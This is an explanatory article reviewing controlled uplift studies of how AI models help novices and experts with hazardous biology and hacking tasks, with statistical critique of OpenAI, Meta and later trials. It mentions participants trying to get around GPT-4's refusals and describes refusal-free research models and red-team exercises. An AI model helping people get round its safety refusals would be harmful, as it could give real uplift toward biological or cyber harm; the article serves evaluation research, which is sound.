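# How much AI helps novices and experts with hazardous tasks: what controlled studies show

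## What an uplift study measures, and how two skill groups can be compared

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance at a task. One group works with the model, while a control group uses the internet and their own knowledge. The models are nearly always large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2024, AI companies and independent research groups have run such studies on tasks, many of them in biology, that resemble steps towards serious harm, to find out whether a model would make a dangerous person more capable.

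Several companies have made public commitments that depend on how much AI helps people with hazardous tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic to identifying whether its models "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that recites a textbook adds nothing for someone who already has the textbook, so the relevant measure is the counterfactual gain, meaning the improvement over what the same person could have managed without the model. That gain probably differs between a beginner and a scientist with ten years of practice.

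### How a trial works

Researchers who test whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory biology must first decide who counts as untrained, and teams use different criteria. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) limited the biology part of its trial to people who had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a degree in the life sciences. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials). Both teams can fairly call their participants novices, but the two groups are rather different, and neither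 represents the general public very well.

Researchers then randomly assign who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more eager and technically skilled would tend to pick AI, and their extra ability would look like an effect of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring each person's expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand and randomizing separately within each level, since a small trial can otherwise have unbalanced groups by chance.

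The control group gets internet access because a real attacker would have it too, but its members must not use AI, since that would shrink the measured effect. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that AI tools are now part of everyday work, which makes it difficult to define a fair control group and to keep its members from using AI.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a substitute task, which may be a written plan, a set of questions, or a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Specialists then grade the results without knowing which participants had the model. This blinding matters most for written work, where a grader who expects AI to help may mark AI-assisted answers generously. The *Principles and Guidelines* also recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order of the submissions, and checking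 that graders agree.

At the end, the researchers compare the two groups on an outcome they chose in advance, such as the average grade or the share of people who finished. The main comparison covers everyone who was offered the model, including those who barely used it. It therefore measures the effect of access, which is lower than the effect of skilled use if many participants use the model badly.

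Uplift trials are few and mostly modest in size. In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two groups, and six concerned biology. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The practitioners did not expect to publish three of them, for security or commercial reasons.

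### Why a model's own test score does not settle the matter

Giving the model an exam is much cheaper. The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 practical troubleshooting questions made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and partners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

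To infer from that result how much the model helps people, one has to assume that the user notices there is a problem, describes it well enough to get the right answer, recognises a wrong answer, and can act on the advice. A novice may fail at any of these steps, and an expert may manage them all but gain little because they already knew the answer. So a model can score high on an exam and still give either group almost no uplift. The *Principles and Guidelines* say that a high benchmark score does not imply better performance by the model's users.

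Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate its responses, has a different limitation. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises tend to end once harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline for what the same people could have done with ordinary web search.

### Facts, planning and manual skill

According to a popular view, AI gives novices the facts they lack, while it saves experts time, helps them outside their own specialty and offers them a second opinion. Chan and colleagues come closest to stating this view outright. They expect AI to give non-experts easier access to biological information, and they expect experts in the relevant field to be more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than any new basic competence. However, they add that people with basic university training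 may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies.

Testing the idea is easier if we separate the things a person might lack. In baking, for example, a beginner may not know facts such as the oven temperature. Someone who has the recipe may still be poor at planning (what to start first, what to prepare the night before) or at troubleshooting, which means finding out why a step failed and choosing what to change. Someone who can explain all of this may still lack the manual skill to shape a loaf.

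Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement gained by practice that is hard to put into written instructions. It includes manual skill and also part of troubleshooting, as when an experienced baker looks at a flat loaf and suspects the yeast before being able to say why. How much of this a language model can pass on is an open question. OpenAI has tried to test some of it with written questions. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 69% on a set of questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in hazardous biology. However, written questions can capture only the tacit knowledge that is easier to explain, and this test measured the model alone, without anyone carrying out a physical task.

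A single overall score cannot distinguish between these needs. Two groups might gain equally, one because it learned facts and the other because it caught a planning error. Chan and colleagues therefore want future trials to use separate measures for information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

### Uplift, differential uplift and the choice of scale

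Let $T$ be the average score of the participants with AI and $C$ the average score of comparable people without it. Uplift is the difference:

$$U = T - C$$

Differential uplift is the experts' uplift minus the novices':

$$D = (T_{\text{expert}} - C_{\text{expert}}) - (T_{\text{novice}} - C_{\text{novice}})$$

A positive $D$ means that experts gained more. $U$ itself can be negative, since a model can mislead people or waste their time. For this reason, the *Principles and Guidelines* use the neutral term "treatment effect" instead of "uplift".

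Many writers express the gain as a ratio instead, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 20% | 15 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 40% | 65% | 25 | 1.6 |

The experts gain more by subtraction, and $D$ is 10 points, but the novices gain far more by division. Both calculations are correct. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people, and the ratio gives the factor by which one person's chances rise. A claim that novices or experts "benefit most" means little unless the reader knows which calculation it is based on. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments and other well-resourced groups may have a small relative gain because they start so high, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

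Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure. It is easy to grasp, and because it has no unit they think it allows comparison across tasks, even where the underlying measure is a subjective quality score. That last claim seems too generous. If a grader's scale runs from 0 to 10, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling; relabel the same scale 1 to 11 and the same rise, now from 3 to 5, is a factor of 1.7. (Differences have a milder version of this trouble, since a step from 2 to 4 need not represent the same improvement as a step from 6 to 8.)

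Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is small. If the 5% in the table came from 2 successes among 40 control novices, one more success in that group would cut the ratio from 4.0 to 2.7, but the difference only from 15 points to 12.5. If no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a model has made a task possible that was impossible without it. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but not if the trial was too small for a rare success to show up.

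The difficulty of the task can distort both measures. A ceiling effect occurs when people already score near the top without help. The *Principles and Guidelines* give the example of experts on tasks they perform almost perfectly, where AI has no room to raise the score. A floor effect occurs when the task is so hard that everyone scores near zero, so the scores don't reflect partial progress. The Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants, had a ceiling effect. Four of the five people without AI passed the first day's work, as did all five with it, so that stage could have shown a gain for one person at most. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task is one that hardly anybody in the control group can finish.

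That advice creates a problem when comparing skill groups. Novices may score near zero, with or without AI, on a task hard enough to challenge experts, while experts may score near the maximum on a task pitched at novices. Either way, $D$ partly reflects the choice of task. Partial credit for intermediate stages helps because it leaves room for both groups' scores to change.

### The four groups

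The formula for $D$ contains four averages, so a full comparison needs four groups: novices without AI, novices with AI, experts without AI and experts with AI, all doing the same task and graded the same way. Most studies have only two of these groups. Some, like that of Gupta and colleagues, compare novices with AI to novices without it. Others compare novices with AI to experts without it, which shows whether AI brings novices up to the experts' unaided level but not how much AI would have helped the experts.

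One exception is OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, which had all four groups. Another is OpenAI's study for the *GPT-4o System Card*, which randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o, or a "helpful-only" research version trained to answer without refusing. Including the helpful-only version helps separate the model's capabilities from the effect of its safety training.

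One reason for the shortage is the number of participants needed. The *Principles and Guidelines* put the sample needed to test a difference between two effects at about four times the sample needed to test one effect. Splitting the same participants four ways instead of two halves the number of people behind each average, and $D$ combines four averages where $U$ combines two. The standard error therefore doubles, and halving it again takes four times the participants. This assumes that $D$ is as large as $U$; if it is half as large, the factor is sixteen. A trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues found would have about 27 people in each group. Showing that novices gained more than experts requires a test of the difference itself. Researchers sometimes rely instead on finding a statistically significant gain for novices and none for experts, but that result could arise simply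 because the expert group was smaller or more varied.

Because researchers can randomly assign AI access but not expertise, other differences between experts and novices might explain part of $D$. These include age, motivation and perhaps how they use AI.

Participants may also just copy the model's answer. If the model alone produces a plan worth 50 points and everybody submits it unchanged, novices who would have scored 5 gain 45 points, and experts who would have scored 40 gain 10. Novices appear to benefit much more, even though the model did the same thing for both groups and nobody learned anything. This is a good reason to add a condition in which the AI does the task alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

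### A plan on paper and work at the bench

The work participants hand in matters as much as who they are. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, specialists rated each part of a written plan for accuracy and completeness and estimated the probability that it would succeed, so their estimate is a judgement about a document. Romero-Severson and colleagues call gains of this kind knowledge-based and distinguish them from "real uplift", an increase in what an untrained person can carry out.

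An early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could process video and sound, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button. A grader reading that instruction might well accept it, but it stops the work at the bench. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on this pilot, argues that plausible instructions tend to score well on text-only tests, even though slight inaccuracies in them cause problems in bench work.

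Paper exercises can also underestimate how much a model helps. A written plan is read once, and its mistakes go uncorrected. In a laboratory, a person can often see that a step has failed, ask the model what went wrong and try again, so a paper exercise may miss help with troubleshooting altogether. Researchers can observe that help directly in bench trials, especially if they divide the work into segments and let someone who fails one segment start the next with sound materials. But bench trials need constant supervision for safety, and the Los Alamos team says they take months to plan and run.

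Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly across written tests, computer-based work and the wet lab. The warning applies especially to differential uplift. If novices' gain is measured in the wet lab and experts' gain on a written test, the difference between the two gains mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of the test.

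## OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 biologists and 50 students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes what OpenAI believed at the time to be the largest study of how AI affects people's access to information about biological threats. Fifty biologists and 50 students worked through five written tasks. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists gained more from the model than the students did, but this doesn't show that AI helps experts more, because the biologists and students used different versions of GPT-4. With only 25 people in each of the four groups, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

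### Design

The biologists had doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a random half of each cohort. The control groups could use databases, articles, search engines and their own knowledge, but any use of generative AI, including the AI summaries built into some search engines, meant disqualification.

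Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote one task for each. Every participant did all five tasks alone, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant needed about three hours, and all but two of the 100 finished. Each task concerned a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

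A virologist at Gryphon with more than ten years' experience graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the grades, and an AI grader also checked them. Accuracy meant including the key steps, completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out, and innovation meant finding new approaches. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

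Under an unusual rule for scoring accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the rubric, because in reality the early failure would have stopped the work. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that someone who made one mistake at the start and got everything else right would score about as badly as someone who found nothing. A gain in points is therefore a rough guide to how much a participant learned, since a model can add several points by catching one early mistake but none by filling in a lot of later detail for someone who has already made one.

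### Results

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students | Experts minus students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

None of the gains in accuracy or completeness was statistically significant by OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also cautions that some of the gain in completeness may reflect how much participants wrote down rather than how much they knew. Language models write long answers full of relevant details, whereas people searching the web don't always record everything they find, even when they think it important.

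Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the other three measures. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because well-known methods were enough for the tasks. Participants with the model were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI also found from the search histories that participants had located relevant published material online more easily than it had expected. The model can add less when the control group already has good sources.

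On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the average accuracy of experts without it. Students' average gain across the five tasks was 0.25 points, or 1.25 points in total, so unless they did much worse with the model on some other task, they must have needed roughly a point or less on each of these two to catch up. The experts' unaided lead on those tasks was therefore probably small. A doctorate in biology may not help much on a written task outside one's own specialty, particularly with internet access.

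### Why the gap is not a measure of expertise

The experts' gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students', so the differential uplift $D$ is 0.63. The two cohorts differed in much besides training, so $D$ does not isolate how much training adds to the benefit of having GPT-4.

Above all, they had different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4, trained to answer hazardous questions directly, and for security reasons withheld it from the students. The students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of their time trying to get around its refusals. A text search found refusals in 30 student conversations, about 10% of them, and in 3 expert conversations, about 1%. (OpenAI also had GPT-4 classify the responses, and this second count found problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Both counts include some technical errors, so it is hard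 to say how much the refusals really cost the students.)

The two versions also differed in ways unrelated to safety, so even students who never got a refusal were using a different tool from the experts. The research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures, and was more likely to cite sources, some of them fictitious. Longer lists alone could raise a completeness score.

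The students also had more education and experience than OpenAI intended, and their median age was 25. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about how students in general would do, or from comparing the students with the experts. If training affects the size of the gain, having students closer to the experts would tend to make the two groups' gains more alike, so the students' extra training doesn't explain why the gains differed. But it is unclear which kind of novice the students' gain of 0.25 applies to.

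The effects of some differences between the groups are harder to judge. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did, which should have favoured the students. OpenAI found no relation between earlier use and accuracy, although the numbers were small. The experts worked at a secure site where a proctor watched their screens, and staff took their phones. OpenAI reports no case of a student in the control group using a chatbot, but if a few had, the students' measured gain would have been smaller.

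In a sample of ten responses from each cohort, OpenAI noticed that the experts had asked more detailed questions. This fits Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some training get more from a model because they can ask more precise questions. But it is an impression from twenty responses, and the experts may have gone into more detail because their model rarely refused.

Later that year, OpenAI fixed the main flaw in a follow-up trial for the *GPT-4o System Card*, where both novices and experts could receive the version without refusals. However, OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart, and the accompanying text does not compare the two groups' gains.

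### How large a difference 100 people can reveal

Even if all the participants had used the same model, the trial would have been too small to show that experts gain more than novices.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the accuracy scores within a group, which is roughly how far a typical participant lies from the group's average. With 25 people, the standard error of that average is $s/\sqrt{25}$, or $0.2s$. $D$ combines four such averages, and the squares of their standard errors add:

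$$SE(D) = \sqrt{4 \times (0.2s)^2} = 0.4s$$

If we assume $s$ is 1.5 points, the standard error of $D$ is 0.6, so the observed 0.63 is about one standard error from zero. Even if expertise made no difference to the gain, about three trials in ten would produce a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.8, so the results are compatible with anything from students gaining about 0.6 points more than experts to experts gaining about 1.8 points more than students.

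Researchers usually want a trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 times its standard error. In this trial, that is 1.7 points, nearly twice the experts' entire gain. If the true difference were exactly the 0.63 points that OpenAI observed, a trial of this size would detect it less than one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would have needed about 180 people in each of the four groups, or more than 700 altogether.

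A trial of that size would be expensive. Also, each time OpenAI runs the evaluation, another group of people learns more about biological threats. OpenAI says it kept the sample small partly for this reason. A study of harmless tasks doesn't have this problem, which is one argument for using them as substitutes.

### The dispute over significance

The public argument was about the simpler question of whether GPT-4 had helped the experts at all. OpenAI summarised its results as "at most a mild uplift" and said the gains were not statistically significant. In a footnote, it conceded that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not then have adjusted for multiple comparisons.

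This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, guards against false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Someone who tests a useless treatment on 20 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. OpenAI tested five metrics on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 tests, so the correction would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this correction belongs in studies that search through many unrelated outcomes without a clear hypothesis. He thought OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have been enough, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, it would have supported the hypothesis. He added that a non-significant result with 25 people per group can't show that there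 is no effect. Walsh compared the trial with a red-team exercise from the same winter, in which the research organisation RAND also found no significant effect, and similarly noted that the same differences could have been significant with more participants.

Marcus is right that a threshold of 0.1% is much too strict for his question, but it is less clear that no correction is needed. Accuracy was one of five outcomes, and OpenAI does not say that it chose accuracy as the main one before seeing the data. If we again assume that $s$ is 1.5, the experts' gain has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 (the chance of a gain at least that large if the model had no effect). Doubling this because there were two cohorts gives 0.04, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Multiplying it by ten, for two cohorts and five outcomes, gives 0.2, which is not. Whether the gain is significant therefore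 depends on a choice that the researchers needed to make in advance. Marcus asks for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, but the five results are not independent, because the same people did every task. If the group with the model happened to contain a few stronger biologists, its scores would have been higher on every task. His comparison to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens by chance only once in 32 times, is therefore weaker than it looks.

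Marcus also points to the number of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, which OpenAI had set as its threshold for concern. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with 1 of the 25 without, and Marcus says that experts could therefore be four times as likely to succeed with the model. But if the model had made no difference, and the same five experts would have reached the threshold in either group, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. This was also the most striking of several comparisons. OpenAI found no significant difference in the number of people who reached the threshold, although that number was higher with GPT-4 on almost all the questions.

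OpenAI did not find the lack of significance reassuring. It argued that standard methods are designed to prevent false positives, but that in a test of dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. A company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may release it, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some effort on precautions. This is a good argument, but OpenAI's very conservative correction and the phrase "at most" don't fit it well. With $s$ at 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain in accuracy runs from almost nothing to about 1.7 points, so "probably mild, possibly larger" would have been a fairer summary.

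OpenAI's statements about significance also help in assessing the differential uplift, because they limit the possible values of $s$. The table shows the two results in standard errors for several values of $s$, assuming scores had the same spread in all four groups.

| Assumed $s$ (points) | Experts' gain of 0.88, in standard errors | Difference between gains of 0.63, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
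| 0.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The difference between the gains would be significant only if $s$ were 0.8 or lower. But then the experts' gain would be at least 3.9 standard errors from zero, which would pass even the 0.1% threshold, and OpenAI says that it did not. If the footnote refers to the experts, it implies that their gain was at least 1.7 standard errors from zero, so $s$ is below about 1.9. Within these limits, the experts probably did gain something from GPT-4, but the trial gives no good evidence that they gained more than the students.

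### o1-preview and the planning of experts

By September 2024 OpenAI had a stronger model, o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that the model can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI therefore rated its biological risk as medium, one level above the low rating it had given GPT-4o the month before. It considered the danger limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also said that non-experts would not be able to create a threat with the model, because doing so requires hands-on laboratory skills the model can't replace.

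The evidence about experts came from two exercises, neither of which was an uplift trial. In one, six biologists spent a week using a version of o1-preview without the final safety training to answer long questions about biological threats. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Only two said it had helped them significantly with information they would not have found online. The biologists complained of invented references and mistakes in the details of very long protocols. The system card introduces this exercise as a comparison of how well experts answer with and without the model, but it then reports the experts' opinions instead. There was no control group, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

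In the other exercise, 44 biologists compared the model's answers with human ones and chose the better answer in each pair. They made 5,575 comparisons across all the models tested. The human answers came from the best-scoring experts in the internet-only group of the GPT-4o trial. For accuracy, the biologists preferred o1-preview's answers to the experts' 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o, which was roughly level with the experts. They also thought o1-preview's procedures would be easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74% of cases.

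In these comparisons, o1-preview often wrote better answers than capable experts with a search engine, even though the experts had been picked for their high scores. OpenAI did not measure how much consulting the model improves an expert's own plan.

OpenAI had even less evidence for its claim about non-experts, since it reported no test in which novices used o1-preview and relied on tests of the model alone. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training scored 69% and GPT-4o scored 67%. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 69% is good. On another set of questions, which asked models to find faults in laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 57% and the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. If anything, such a large improvement in troubleshooting is a reason to wonder whether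 novices might get further than before.

OpenAI may well have been right about novices, but only a trial of unskilled people doing lab work could show that. OpenAI was still developing such a test with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview, and it described the written questions as an early indicator. In December 2024 OpenAI gave the full o1 model the same medium rating, again reasoning that it could help experts with planning.

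### What followed

Both evaluations are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable and the GPT-4 that OpenAI tested in the first trial had no access to the web or data-analysis tools. OpenAI has since turned the format of long questions about the five stages into an automated test, in which one model answers and another grades. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies this test to two models that anyone can download. It reports that versions of them that don't refuse requests, along with several competitors' models, seem able to put together relevant information for all five stages.

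The automated version has no human participants, although OpenAI listed them as its first design principle in 2024. OpenAI's reason was that a person can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on a poor answer.

Other trials have also tested people, but with different tasks or comparisons. In the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers worked in a laboratory, and Romero-Severson and colleagues gave some of them o1. A much larger laboratory trial with novices came later. Anthropic had people write long plans, which specialists graded. Some researchers have compared novices who had AI with experts who did not, and others have compared generalist scientists with specialists. Meta had novices and security professionals attempt hacking tasks, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded and nobody needs to handle anything dangerous.

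## Trials of hacking tasks with novices and security professionals

In 2024, Meta had 62 employees try to break into practice computers, first with a search engine and then with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices got slightly further and security professionals slightly less far, the reverse of OpenAI's biology result. But neither change was statistically significant, and because everyone used the model second, the novices may have improved through practice. Two later trials that randomly assigned the AI also found larger gains for less skilled people, though only one found a big difference. By the spring of 2026, AI agents could finish some of the same tasks with hardly any human help, so the user's skill now matters less on such tasks.

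### Meta's study

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) counted 31 of the volunteers as experts because they reported, for example, attacking systems professionally with the owner's permission, entering hacking competitions or holding a hacking certificate. The other 31 counted as novices, although they all worked at a technology company and could use a Linux command line.

Each stage lasted an hour and had its own target. The task had four phases: finding out what was running on the target, identifying a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. A reviewer checked each person's recorded commands against fixed criteria, so writing a long, polished answer did not raise the score. Both groups had the same unmoderated version of Llama, which avoids the main flaw in OpenAI's trial.

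| With the model, compared with the first hour | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved per phase, where a person reached the same phase in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Felt they learned faster or more efficiently | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Found the work less mentally demanding | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

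The novices' 22% gain amounts to seven extra phases among 31 people, or about a quarter of a phase each. No novice took full control of a target in either hour. Wan and colleagues report the experts' change only as a percentage, but 31 experts could complete at most 124 phases, so a 6% drop is also at most about a quarter of a phase each. The differential uplift $D$ (experts minus novices) is therefore between about −0.2 and −0.5 phases per person.

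Meta's general report on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes this as "insignificant uplift" for both groups. That phrase can easily be read as "no important uplift", which the data can't establish. If we treat each completed phase as an independent event, the standard error of the logarithm of the novices' ratio, 39/32, is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{39}} \approx 0.24$$

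and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 1.95. The novices' result is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer phases to nearly twice as many. In their appendix, Wan and colleagues are more careful, and say they can't tell whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or some bias in the design.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Hacking ability varies widely, so in a study with separate groups, a few strong participants in one group can outweigh the effect of the model. A before-and-after study reduces this problem by comparing people with themselves. Each person's ability affects both scores and largely cancels out.

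The disadvantage is that something other than the model may have changed between the two hours. Let $U$ be the true uplift and $q$ the change that would have happened in the second hour anyway. The study measures $U + q$ and cannot separate the two. Practice would make $q$ positive, since participants had spent an hour on a similar problem and started the next one five to ten minutes later. Other factors could make it negative, since some sessions may have run into people's meetings, and one participant sat through the model's long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Wan and colleagues randomised which target came first, which controls for one target being easier than the other but not for $q$.

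For the comparison between skill groups, the study measures

$$D + (q_{\text{expert}} - q_{\text{novice}})$$

Novices probably learn more from a first hour of hacking than professionals do, so the effect of practice probably doesn't cancel out when the two groups' gains are compared. If it did, the design would be better at comparing novices with experts than at measuring the uplift of either. A technical failure also delayed the second stage to a later day for seven of the 31 experts, who had lost some of their momentum by then. Both problems would make novices appear to gain more than experts even if the model had no effect.

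Meta could have fixed most of this by having a random half of each group use the model in the first hour instead of the second. Practice would then have raised the scores with and without AI by the same amount on average. However, people who learned something from the model in the first hour would still have known it in the second. Using separate groups with and without AI would avoid both problems but require considerably more people.

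### Why the direction differs from OpenAI's result

The difference between the trials may be due to chance. Neither provides good evidence that one skill group gained more than the other, and two noisy estimates will often have opposite signs. OpenAI's students also met more refusals than its experts did, a disadvantage that Meta's novices didn't have.

If the reversal is real, it may have happened because experts lost time reading and checking the model's suggestions. The survey gives some support to this explanation. One expert complained that the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be", and six experts found the work more demanding with the model, compared with two novices. However, experts who reached the same phase in both hours were slightly faster the second time, and nobody measured how long they spent checking.

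Floor and ceiling effects explain less. The novices averaged about one phase out of four without the model, so they were near the floor, which would hide gains rather than create them. The targets were easy by the standards of the service that supplied them, so experts may have had little room to improve, but that wouldn't make them perform worse.

The most plausible explanation seems to be that the model was too weak. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 405B attack a simulated target on its own, it generally failed to get beyond the early stages. An expert in the human study found it good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at finding specific ways in. A model like this could help a beginner who is stuck at the start but offer a professional very little. The novices' largest apparent gain was in the second phase, identifying a vulnerability, although this gain wasn't significant either.

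Participants' opinions in the survey were poor predictors of how much time they saved, with all correlations below 0.2. This is another reason to be cautious about the biologists' favourable opinions of o1-preview.

### Later trials that separate skill levels

The closest successor to Meta's study is a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave a random half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the trial compared novices with "technical" participants, only some of whom had a background in security.

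Hardly anyone finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, which makes $D$ −13 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence of higher uplift for novices. If the 157 people had split evenly into four groups and all attempted this attack, the standard error of $D$ would be about 13 points at a 20% success rate and 16 points at a 50% rate. So the observed difference is about one standard error or less from zero, much as in OpenAI's trial.

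Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were also 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences aren't statistically significant, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the novices who finished with AI weren't comparable to those who finished without it, even though the original groups were.

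The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This fits the early gain in Meta's study. Refusals may have reduced the benefit, since half the participants with AI got at least one, and 40% of those participants had to ask three or more follow-up questions.

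*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial, found a much clearer difference between skill groups. It studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for weaknesses, and defenders use it to understand malicious software. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, and the researchers randomly chose which one each person analysed with AI. This design keeps some of the advantage of Meta's, but the AI doesn't always come last.

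The novices' comprehension rate, which is their score for understanding the program divided by the time they took, rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. The experts gained little. The novices must therefore have started at about half the experts' rate, so they gained more in absolute as well as percentage terms.

The experts sometimes did worse because the model invented things, particularly when they used it to look for vulnerabilities. It was better at recognising standard algorithms, which participants with AI dealt with up to 2.4 times as fast. That may help explain the pattern, since experts have seen many of these algorithms before. The novices already had some relevant experience. Basque and colleagues recruited people who had used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken courses in malware analysis, and participants reported their own level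 of expertise.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested only novices, but compared stronger and weaker ones. Thirty-eight people made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and got 0.88 steps further on average with AI-generated code than with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, was not significant. Among people who worked in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers with AI. Part of this could be regression to the mean. If people were ranked by their scores without AI, some of those at the bottom had done unusually badly by chance and would have improved on their next attempt anyway.

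Data from hacking competitions seem to contradict these trials. Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta used, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with AI had up to 4.1 times the output of those without it, while weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it. But the advantage in the share of challenges solved was smaller among the best 5% of teams (1.7 times) than overall (3.2 times). Which group gained more therefore depends on whether gains are measured by speed or by challenges solved.

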